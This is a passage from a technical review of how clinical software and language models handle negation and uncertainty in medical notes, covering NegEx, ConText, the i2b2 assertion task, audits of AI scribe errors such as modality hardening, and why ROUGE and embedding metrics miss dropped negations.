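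There is some support for both explanations. Models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often than that of research findings, possibly because radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt and models have learned them. Belem and colleagues also cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for confident wording appeared after training on human feedback. In their own study, they found no meaningful link between how strongly a model agreed with a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty, so models don't seem to strengthen claims just because they agree with them.

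The main cause in strong models is therefore most likely learned style, with compression adding to it. Misreading probably matters more in weaker models. None of these studies isolated the effect of training on human feedback on summaries. Researchers could test this by having a model summarise the same abstracts at a fixed length before and after that training.

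## How clinical software labels findings as present, absent or uncertain

A program that checks whether a summary has dropped a "denies" or a "possible" must identify whether the source describes each finding as present, absent or uncertain. Hospitals had software for this before language models existed, because they needed it to search their records. A search for "pneumonia" returns every note that contains the word, including notes in which a doctor rules pneumonia out.

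Denials are common in some kinds of note. In *ConText*, Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) studied 1,620 mentions of 55 conditions in 90 emergency department reports and found that 773 (48%) were denials. Search engines couldn't filter them out. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* that search systems generally skipped words such as "no" and "not", treating them as too common to index.

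The problem affected research as well as searches by doctors. *Evaluation of negation phrases in narrative clinical reports* (2001) describes a system that selected groups of patients for researchers, and its performance depended largely on telling present findings from absent ones. Chapman, Chu and Dowling wanted to detect disease outbreaks from emergency notes, where counting coughs that patients denied having would be useless.

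### How NegEx works

Larger programs for processing medical text could already detect negation in 2001, but that part was hard to extract and reuse. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues therefore wrote NegEx, a small program that only decides whether a finding is absent. By 2007 it worked like this, one sentence at a time:

1. Find the findings. A separate program compares the sentence with a list of medical terms and marks every match.
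2. Find the triggers, which are phrases that usually deny something. Most come before the finding ("no", "denies", "without"), but a few come after it ("unlikely").
3. Discard false triggers. "No increase in swelling" contains "no", but the swelling is still there. "Gram negative" describes a type of bacteria.
4. Label as absent every finding within the trigger's range. The range allows up to five words between trigger and finding, and ends early at a stopping word such as "but".

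The 2001 version of NegEx had no stopping words. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", an example from *ConText*, it would have labelled both symptoms absent, because only four words separate "denies" from "dizziness". With "but" as a stopping word, NegEx labels only the headache absent.

Chapman and colleagues tested the 2001 version of NegEx on 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from intensive-care discharge summaries, which three doctors had labelled by hand. It caught 77.8% of the findings the doctors had labelled absent (its sensitivity) and correctly left 94.5% of the other findings unmarked (its specificity). An older program, which applied every negation up to the end of the sentence, had a higher sensitivity (88.3%) but a lower specificity (85.3%). NegEx's five-word limit kept it from wrongly marking many findings as absent, but also made it miss absent findings at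 the end of long lists.

The overall specificity slightly overstates NegEx's performance, because half of the sentences contained none of its triggers and the program couldn't wrongly label anything in them absent. In the other half, specificity was 82.5%.

Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the findings that NegEx correctly labelled absent, which is why such a simple program works. But one bad entry in its lists can cause many errors. NegEx wrongly labelled 49 findings absent, and 16 of those errors came from the trigger "versus". In "pneumonia versus bronchitis", the word expresses doubt about which disease the patient has. The list of false triggers also included "no further", so the program usually missed the denial in phrases like "no further bleeding".

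### What ConText adds

ConText applies the same method to three questions about each finding. It starts with a default answer to each question and changes it only if the finding is in range of a trigger.

| Question | Default | Other answers | Some triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | Affirmed | Negated | "no", "denies" |
| Who has it? | The patient | Someone else | "mother", "father" |
| When? | Recent | Historical | "history", "previous" |
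| | | Hypothetical | "if", "return" |

A trigger's range normally runs to the end of the sentence instead of stopping after five words. *ContextD*, which describes a Dutch version of the program, explains that the range runs back to the beginning of the sentence when the trigger follows the finding, as in "viral infection is ruled out". Each question also has its own words that end the range. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", "patient" ends the range of "mother", so the program assigns the heart failure (CHF) to the mother and the chest pain to the patient.

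Applying the published rules by hand to the example note from the beginning gives these results:

| Sentence | NegEx | ConText | Correct status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | Absent | Negated | Absent |
| Possible pneumonia on X-ray | Not absent | Affirmed, recent, patient's | Possible |
| Mother had breast cancer | Not absent | Someone else's | Someone else's |
| Return if fever develops | Not absent | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |

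NegEx can only separate absent findings from all others, so it groups the pneumonia, the mother's cancer and the hypothetical fever together. ConText labels three of the four findings correctly, but the 2007 version has no label for uncertainty, so it labels the pneumonia as a current illness of the patient. This error is a case of modality hardening. Later versions added the label "possible".

Both programs fail on "This is not the source of the infection", an example from Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues. They label the infection absent because "not" is a trigger and only four words, none of them a stopping word, separate it from "infection". But the patient has an infection, and the sentence only denies that something is its source.

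Such cases are hard to distinguish by word order. "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection" have almost the same structure, but the patient has an infection only in the first. A later rule for NegEx stops "not" from negating a finding that follows "the", which would label both examples correctly, but ConText didn't include it. The rule would presumably cause new errors, such as marking the pneumonia as present in "The scan did not show the pneumonia we suspected".

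### How accurate the rules were

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on the 90 emergency reports. The table compares their results with those for NegEx. The specificities for ConText are calculated from the counts they published.

| Program and label | Findings with that label | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx, absent | 343 | 77.8% | 94.5% |
| ConText, absent | 773 | 97.0% | 97.3% |
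| ConText, hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| ConText, historical | 98 | 67.4% | 98.5% |
| ConText, someone else's | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

High specificity is weak evidence of accuracy when a label is rare. ConText caught only four of the eight findings that belonged to someone other than the patient, and a program that never used that label would also score 100% specificity.

ConText's much better result on absent findings doesn't prove that its negation rules are better. It was tested on a different kind of note and handled 55 conditions instead of a broad medical vocabulary. Other software had already dealt with some difficult cases, such as recognising that "afebrile" means no fever. The correct answers also came from a single doctor, who revised some of his labels after seeing where they differed from the software's.

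Stopping words caused some of the errors on hypothetical findings. In one report, a patient was told to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her, shortness of breath, and peripheral edema". The word "her" ended the range of "return", so ConText labeled the shortness of breath and edema as current symptoms. Changing the list of stopping words can't fully solve this, because ConText doesn't recognize "which was discussed with her" as a side remark.

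Errors like these may matter less when a program combines all the mentions of a condition in a report. In a test on 30 of the reports, software using ConText still agreed well with a doctor on whether each condition was acute, chronic or absent. Chapman and colleagues suggest that repetition in the reports made up for some of the errors. A short summary may mention a finding only once, with no other mention to correct a wrong label.

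### The 2010 i2b2 task

In 2010 the i2b2 project held a competition that became the standard test for this kind of software. Each team received hospital notes with the medical problems already marked, and its program had to give each problem one of the six assertion labels. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports that the notes came from hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh. The teams had 11,967 labelled problems for training, and the organisers tested the programs on another 18,550.

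Nearly all the best programs learned from the labelled examples, though many also used hand-written rules. *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, gives detailed results for one of these programs, from the American research organisation MITRE. The table compares MITRE's program with the winner, by a team under Berry de Bruijn. It shows F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision (the share of a program's uses of a label that are correct) and are high only when both are high.

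| Label | Share of test findings | Winner | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 70.2% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Absent | 19.5% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Possible | 4.8% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Hypothetical | 3.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Conditional | 0.9% | 26.3% | 42.2% |
| Someone else's | 0.8% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| Average over findings | | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| Average over labels | | 75.3% | 78.4% |

The competition ranked programs by micro-average, which here is the share of findings labeled correctly. Present and absent findings make up almost 90% of the test, so they largely determine this score. A program that labeled all of them correctly and called every other finding present would score 89.7%, despite attributing every relative's illness to the patient and recording every suspected disease as confirmed. Its macro-average, which weights the six labels equally, would be only 32%.

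The choice of average also affects the ranking. MITRE's program had a higher macro-average, which gives every label equal weight, than the winner. So did the original entry by Kim and colleagues, which finished sixth out of 21 but had a macro-average of 76.4%. They later raised this to 79.8% with changes aimed at the rare labels. These changes used patterns they had noticed, such as that doctors often put a question mark before a possible finding and that sections headed "Allergies" often contained conditional findings.

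A rare label isn't always hard to assign. The rarest label, for findings in someone other than the patient, was much easier to assign than "possible", because most such findings are in a section headed "Family History". MITRE's program labelled 113 of these findings correctly, and 104 of them came from such a section.

MITRE's program made 1,219 mistakes, and in 858 of them (70%) it wrongly labelled a finding present. These included 383 of the 883 findings that should have been labelled possible, 112 of the 171 that should have been labelled conditional and 264 of the 3,609 that should have been labelled absent. "Present" was the program's default label, so it labelled a finding present whenever it missed the cue for a different label.

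### Rules, fine-tuned models and prompted models

The most direct recent comparison of methods comes from Kocaman and colleagues, who tested several kinds of labeller on the i2b2 data in 2025. All of them work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical text software, including some of the labellers that did well in the test. These are the main F1 scores:

| Labeller | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Conditional | Someone else's |
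|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx (rules) | – | 89.7% | – | – | – | – |
| John Snow Labs' rules | – | 92.9% | 70.8% | – | – | 83.5% |
| BioBERT (fine-tuned) | 97.5% | 97.2% | 78.7% | 91.8% | 59.0% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (fine-tuned) | 97.6% | 97.5% | 75.9% | 91.1% | – | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 93.7% | 89.1% | 69.2% | 67.7% | – | 80.5% |

Both models fine-tuned on labelled i2b2 notes beat GPT-4o on every label they shared. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, is far smaller than the Llama model. The company's rules also beat GPT-4o on all three labels they covered.

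The overall scores are harder to compare because the models weren't all given the same test. Llama scored 96.2% and BioBERT 95.7%, but only BioBERT was scored on the conditional label. The caption of the results table says the researchers merged "conditional" with "hypothetical" for Llama and GPT-4o. But the text says they excluded it for Llama, and the test set for both models is smaller by exactly 148 findings, the number labeled conditional, so they seem to have dropped the hardest label. If Llama had been tested on those 148 findings and got half of them wrong, its overall score would have fallen to about 95.7%, the same as BioBERT's.

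The comparison also favours some labellers over others. The rules for using the i2b2 data forbid sending it to outside services, so the researchers gave GPT-4o a disguised version in which they had replaced medical terms as well as personal details, which may have made some sentences harder to interpret. NegEx had an advantage because its score leaves out the 24% of absent findings that it failed to match with a medical term.

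Speed also matters to a hospital with millions of notes. Kocaman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama model took about 100 times as long as one of the company's smaller models, even though Llama ran on a graphics processor and the smaller model ran on an ordinary processor.

*Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, Yu and Wang, 2024) also found that fine-tuning helped. On a smaller set of i2b2 findings, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 98% on absent findings with fine-tuning and 86% to 93% without it. ConText scored 74%, and ChatGPT 3.5 scored 53% to 69%, depending on the prompt.

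Ji and colleagues' fine-tuned model also scored 96% on "possible", far above any result in the tables here, probably because its task was easier. They describe asking the model whether a finding belonged to a given category, which is simpler than choosing among six labels, and only 42 of their test findings were "possible".

Neither comparison included a language model from 2026, so newer models may now match fine-tuned ones. Worked examples in the prompt could also help. Wu and colleagues tested 95 language models on 87 clinical tasks, including the i2b2 labels. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the average score of 91 of the models. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11. These averages cover all the tasks, so the effect on assertion labels could differ.

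Experts disagree about whether newer methods have made rules obsolete. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) states that there is no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText. This claim is hard to reconcile with the i2b2 results, where trained models do clearly better, but it is more defensible for notes unlike a model's training data. Rules also let a person find exactly which trigger caused an error and correct it. They remain a reasonable choice for plain denials, but a fine-tuned model is a better choice for a hospital that needs the rarer labels and has suitable training examples.

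### Why "possible" is so hard

The best score on "possible" in these tables rose from 64% in 2010 to 79% in 2025, but it is still far below the scores on "present" and "absent". Rule-based labellers also do worse on possible findings. In the test by Kocaman and colleagues, the company's rules scored 92.9% on absent findings and 70.8% on possible ones.

The single label "possible" has to cover everything between a remote chance and near certainty. A radiologist who describes lung changes as "consistent with pneumonia" might be making a diagnosis or merely not ruling one out. An annotator has to decide how much doubt is enough for "possible", and another annotator could reasonably decide differently. NegEx's list of denials included "unlikely" and "doubt", even though both words express uncertainty.

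Annotators find the finer distinctions harder. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (2025), Bunnell, Reedy and colleagues had eight clinical experts label findings in children's medical notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the experts scored 0.96 for findings they labelled either present or absent, but 0.62 when all five labels were included. The drop reflects several labels, so it doesn't measure disagreement about "possible" alone.

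Annotators don't always disagree about uncertain findings, though. Two of the doctors in the NegEx study labelled findings in the same 200 sentences as present, absent or ambiguous, and they disagreed about only one finding. They had a single category for everything unclear, and agreement probably gets worse when annotators must also separate a possible finding from a hypothetical or conditional one.

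Inconsistent labels limit what a model can learn. Clark and colleagues found two almost identical sentences about drug allergies in the i2b2 data, one labelled present and the other conditional. They also found a problem described in the note as resolved but labelled present, contrary to the annotation guidelines. Such labels can lower a program's score even when its answer is sensible.

The scope of a hedge can also be unclear. One scan in the i2b2 data showed "question of pulmonary nodules in the chest", followed by a list that included liver metastases. MITRE's program applied "question of" to the whole list and labelled the metastases possible. The annotators labelled them present, because they read only the nodules as being in doubt.

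### Moving to another hospital

A labeller can depend on one hospital's habits. MITRE's program relied on the "Family History" heading to recognise illnesses in relatives, and whenever it labelled a relative's illness as the patient's, the finding was outside such a section. It would probably make this error more often in a hospital whose doctors mention relatives in the main text. The mix of labels also differs between sets of records. Absent findings made up 19% of the i2b2 test but 48% of the mentions in the emergency reports. If a program that labels findings present by default missed the same share of cues in both, it would be wrong much more often in the emergency reports.

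Training on one kind of note may not help much with another. MITRE's program included a component trained on the radiology reports in the BioScope corpus to identify the scope of cues. Adding its output raised the overall score on the i2b2 notes by only 0.1 points, which could have been chance. Clark and colleagues suspect that the radiology reports were too different from the i2b2 notes.

Bunnell and colleagues used labelling software from John Snow Labs on children's notes from 12 American institutions, and the results were much worse than the company's own scores on i2b2. The experts marked 1,834 findings as present. The software labelled 904 of them present and 101 absent, and gave the other 829 a different label or none at all. It therefore mistook present for absent in only a minority of the findings it missed. In many other cases it gave no label because it hadn't recognised the symptom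 as a medical term. When the researchers counted only findings that both the experts and the software had labelled present or absent, the two agreed 87% of the time. The change of hospital doesn't explain the whole gap between these results and the company's scores, because the children's notes also differed from the i2b2 data in other ways.

Scores fell even more when Ji and colleagues tried the same methods on notes about sleep disorders. The best score for any method dropped from 98% to 50% on absent findings and from 96% to 57% on possible ones. The score for ConText, which is rule-based, also fell from 74% to 30% on absent findings. But the sleep test contained only 15 absent findings and 9 possible ones, too few to give reliable percentages.

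Adapting a labeller to local notes recovers some of the loss. Bunnell and colleagues combined the company's software with their own rules and a model of word meanings, then tuned the result on the experts' labels. On 381 new findings, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.6%. A hospital can run a check of this size itself, but a random sample would contain too few of the rare labels to measure accuracy on them well. At the i2b2 frequencies, 400 findings would include about 19 labelled possible and about three that concern someone other than the patient, so the hospital would need to find more examples of both.

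## Polarity and status errors in clinical notes written by AI

Audits of AI-written notes rarely use the six i2b2 labels, but some describe errors in enough detail to identify those that change a finding's status. The most detailed is the census that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, anonymized as A, B and C. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one, for a total of 565 notes.

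None of the consultations involved real patients. In 57, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American appointments. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, most of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. These details didn't inflate the overall error rate. The share of notes with a verified error was 43.4% for the British consultations and less than 20% for the ones the researchers wrote.

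The scribes also had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital system would have supplied. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

### From 13,678 candidates to 618 findings

Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. In each of 11 searches it looked for one known kind of error, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

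Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each candidate with the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if that was at all defensible. A candidate counted as verified if both models upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld it. Only 618 candidates, in 177 notes, were verified.

One error can appear several times among the 618 findings. If a note wrongly records a heart tracing (ECG) as done, the pass for invented content and the pass for plans written as done might both report it. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which gave about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, based on how similar the descriptions were, gave between 352 and 529. Repeated findings don't affect the 31.3% figure, because each note counts once however many findings it has.

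Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 out of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample, so false alarms are probably uncommon. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Either the models reject many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these checks which explanation is right. They build evaluation tools commercially, though they didn't use their own products in the census.

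### Six kinds of status error

The researchers used software to group findings with similar descriptions. It formed 17 groups, and six of them mainly concern whether something was present, done or said:

| Error in the note | Findings | Consultations | Critical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | 42 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 30 |
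| Advice never given, or negative history never asked about | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | 11 |

"Critical" means the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Claude Opus 5 assigned these grades, and the two clinicians agreed with it exactly on 25 of the 32 findings they graded.

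The six groups contain 135 findings, or 22% of the total. The number of consultations better shows how widespread an error is, because one mistake can produce many findings. Some consultations may appear in several rows, so the six groups affect between 11 and 38 of the 142 consultations.

The false denials, which cover only swelling and redness, are polarity errors. In one consultation, a patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but Scribe C's note recorded swelling and redness as denied. The pass that looked for reversed polarity on any subject produced 24 verified findings, about 4% of the total, and other passes may have found more polarity errors.

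Recording a planned test as done or a treatment option as prescribed is modality hardening. One clinician planned to arrange an ECG with reception, but Scribe C recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. A colleague might then look for a result that doesn't exist. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed.

The largest of the six groups comes from remote consultations. During one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C still produced an examination section describing the patient's rash. The rash is present in both the conversation and the note, so comparing assertion labels wouldn't catch this error, which is that the note presents the patient's report as a clinician's observation. The 42 findings in this group represent about 13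 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other consultations were remote, so these findings don't give an error rate for telephone calls.

In one error from the group for invented advice and history, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient received this advice during the current consultation. The group also includes negative history that nobody asked about, which would cover "no fever" when fever never came up. Fox and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of error. An invented negative, like a false symptom, gives the next clinician no reason to ask about it.

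The clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues argue that this isn't a negation error, because the scribe treated a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. By the definition used here, it is also a polarity error, because the correction contains the cue "not" and the note affirms what the clinician denied. All 11 findings come from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show only that such errors can happen.

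Some status errors fall outside the six groups. In a recorded consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B noted a definite aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Fox and colleagues count this error among 111 findings on allergies and medication, which they don't divide by status.

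Another group of 18 findings, all from one consultation, involves illnesses assigned to the wrong relative. For example, a grandmother's breast cancer became the mother's. The assertion label would still be "someone else's", so comparing labels would miss this error too.

### What the review instruction changes

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their results depended on the instruction to refute. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a lenient instruction to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

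| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of models, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The headline figure of one note in three therefore depends on using a strict standard, and on which model applies it. Under the lenient standard, nearly every note had something to correct. Neither figure can be taken as the true error rate, because there is no agreed list of the real errors to check them against.

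The strict instruction also affected some kinds of error much more than others. In the full census, the panel verified 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measurements, which reviewers can settle by comparing two numbers. It verified 14.4% of candidates for reversed polarity and 8.0% of those for history written up as examination. The lowest rate of all was for plans or possibilities written as done or definite, where it verified 25 of 552 candidates (4.5%). (The table of status errors has 46 findings of this kind, because other passes found some of them too.)

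Modality hardening, in which a scribe turns a hedge or a plan into a fact, is easy to defend as a reasonable inference. The strict instruction told reviewers to reject a candidate if the scribe had made a justified clinical inference, and a reviewer can often argue that a planned test probably went ahead or that a likely diagnosis was effectively confirmed. Under the lenient instruction, reviewers verified at least 63% of candidates for every kind of error with enough candidates to measure. If they verified 63% of all 552 candidates, the count would be about 350 instead of 25. The frequency of modality hardening is therefore one of the least certain results in the census.

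The independent clinician reviewed only four rejected candidates and graded all of them as critical. All four resemble the errors in the six groups. In one, a clinician had explained a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, and the scribe wrote that the patient had one. Two more came from a single exchange, in which two scribes turned a clinician's speculation and a patient's ambiguous "yes" into a confirmed list of medicines. The fourth concerned examination findings.

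### Counting sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used doctors instead of models to find errors. They recruited 50 doctors and had two of them check each note against the transcript of the consultation. They counted any sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support as a hallucination, and classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

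| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were still over three times as many major omissions.

Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 (about 30%) were negation errors, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most worrying kind, because a reader who finds two contradictory statements may not be able to tell which is true. Most of the negation errors appeared in the care plan. The definition excludes the reverse error, in which a note lists a symptom that the patient denied. The doctors may have classed such errors as fabrications, so 56 could be an undercount of polarity errors.

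All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which promotes itself on its *CREOLA* page as a supplier of AI scribes. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the company suggests that newer models probably make fewer errors.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, so it doesn't describe any particular scribe. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, over a quarter of all the hallucinations counted, while one of the best experiments produced three in the same number of notes. The average also seems to include 25 notes that doctors wrote for comparison.

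One of the better prompts instructed the model to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever". Compared with an earlier prompt, it reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The researchers changed several other instructions at the same time, so the negation instruction may not have caused the improvement.

Negation errors made up a much larger share of the hallucinations here than reversed polarity did in the census, where it accounted for about 5% of the findings that weren't omissions. Part of the gap is probably because Asgari and colleagues sorted hallucinations into only four types, with none for wrong doses, dates or people, so each type has a larger share. The models and the standards of review also differed.

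### When the source is a written note

Summarising a finished note should be easier than writing one from a conversation, with its interruptions and changes of mind, because a clinician has already recorded what was present and what was absent. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of summarising with notes from 100 real visits to a San Francisco emergency department.

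They separated information that the original note contradicted (inaccuracies) from information that had no counterpart in it (hallucinations). The table gives the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind:

| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 47% |

The 42% figure overstates hallucination. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed for privacy, and in many others it added standard follow-up advice that the clinician hadn't written down.

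GPT-4 made only ten inaccuracies, which Williams and colleagues sorted into six categories. Their example for each category involves polarity or status:

| Original note | GPT-4's summary |
|---|---|
| Negative on an eye-movement test for patients with dizziness | Positive |
| Abnormal pelvic scan | Normal |
| Never smoked | Former smoker |
| Painkiller ordered but not given | Given |
| Follow-up appointments already scheduled | Patient advised to arrange them |
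| Interim plan, later replaced | Final plan |

Ten errors are too few for reliable percentages, but they suggest that when GPT-4 contradicted a written source, it usually got polarity or status wrong. The errors also went in both directions. For example, GPT-4 turned a scheduled appointment into advice, the opposite of modality hardening.

GPT-4 contradicted the notes far less often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but left out relevant information almost as often. The drop in contradictions fits the earlier evidence that stronger models handle negation better when the text supplies the facts. The similar omission rates suggest that omissions may not decline as quickly. In five cases, GPT-4 left out a relevant negative finding from the examination, such as the patient having no fever.

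An emergency doctor scored the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 to 7. The averages were 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations, so most errors of each kind had little potential for harm.

### How common these errors are beside others

Omissions are more common than polarity errors in all three studies. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions and 56 negation errors. Of the emergency summaries, 47% had an omission and 10% had an inaccuracy of any kind. The census has 143 findings of omission and 24 findings from the pass for reversed polarity.

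The census probably understates omissions, because models often fail to notice missing information, as its companion study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found. Omissions make up 23% of errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The gap is smaller when notes are counted instead of errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in working clinics, physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, compared with 15.4% in the census.

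Status errors in the broader sense are much more common than reversed polarity. The six groups in the census contain 135 findings, almost as many as there are omissions. The model graded 93% of them as critical, compared with 73% of the other findings, so they are also more serious than average if its grades are right.

None of these studies establishes whether AI makes more status errors than doctors do. The census has no notes written by people. In Asgari and colleagues' study, notes written by doctors had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two for 100 hospital stays and found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician's, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*,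 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2025 rated the AI's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete, without knowing who had written each one. Neither of the last two comparisons reports polarity errors separately.

### From sentences to patients

A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence can still affect many notes, because the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, a note of average length would have a 1 − 0.9853²⁹ chance of containing at least one hallucination, or about 35%. For negation errors alone, which affected 0.43% of sentences, the chance would be about 12%. Under the same assumption, a patient with ten such notes would have roughly a 70% chance of having at least one negation error in them.

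These figures are too high if errors cluster, as they did in the census, where most notes had no verified finding and one had 18. They are also calculated as if nobody corrects the notes and every note has the average error rate from a study of an old model. But even a much lower rate would affect many people in a health system that produces millions of notes.

A single reversal can also matter more than many harmless errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got only 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, but one of those errors was recording a prawn allergy as "nil known".

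Clinicians are supposed to catch such errors before they sign a note, but Fox and colleagues didn't measure how often they do. In a scribe company's study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the software's extra findings may be false alarms, but if many are real, a clinician's signature provides limited protection.

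Once a clinician has signed a note, others may copy from it. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes in hospital records. A false denial could spread this way to readers who can't check it against the original conversation.

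## What faithfulness metrics do when a statement is negated

Clinicians miss some of the errors in AI-written notes, and checking every note against its source would take too long, so developers rely heavily on automatic metrics. The main kinds measure word overlap or embedding similarity, check answers to questions about the text, test for entailment, or use an LLM judge. All of them can give a high score to a summary that has lost a "no", but each kind misses the omission at a different step.

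### Counting shared words

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference text, usually a summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Precision is the share of the summary's words (or pairs) that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's that appear in the summary. The usual score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

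Suppose the reference is "The patient has no history of chest pain" and the summary leaves out "no". All seven words of the summary match, so precision is 7/7 and recall is 7/8, which gives 0.93. For word pairs, precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/7, which gives 0.77. Two other summaries show how little these scores have to do with meaning:

| Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
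| The patient has history of chest pain | No | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| The patient has no history of back pain | No | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| She has never had chest pain | Yes | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The reversed sentence gets the highest score and the correct one gets the lowest. The penalty for omitting a "no" also shrinks as the text gets longer. A summary identical to a 200-word reference except for one missing "no" has a ROUGE-1 score above 0.99.

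*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, GO FIGURE, which added a growing number of errors, including negated verbs, to reference summaries. ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

### Comparing embeddings

Embedding metrics try to compare meaning instead of wording. A model called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The metric then measures how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

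cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the directions are identical. BERTScore applies the same idea to single words, pairing each word with the most similar word in the other text and averaging the similarities. In the chest pain example, seven of the eight words have an obvious match, so only the unmatched "no" can lower the score much.

A small edit often leaves an embedding almost unchanged, even when it reverses the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so by this measure the negation was the smaller change.

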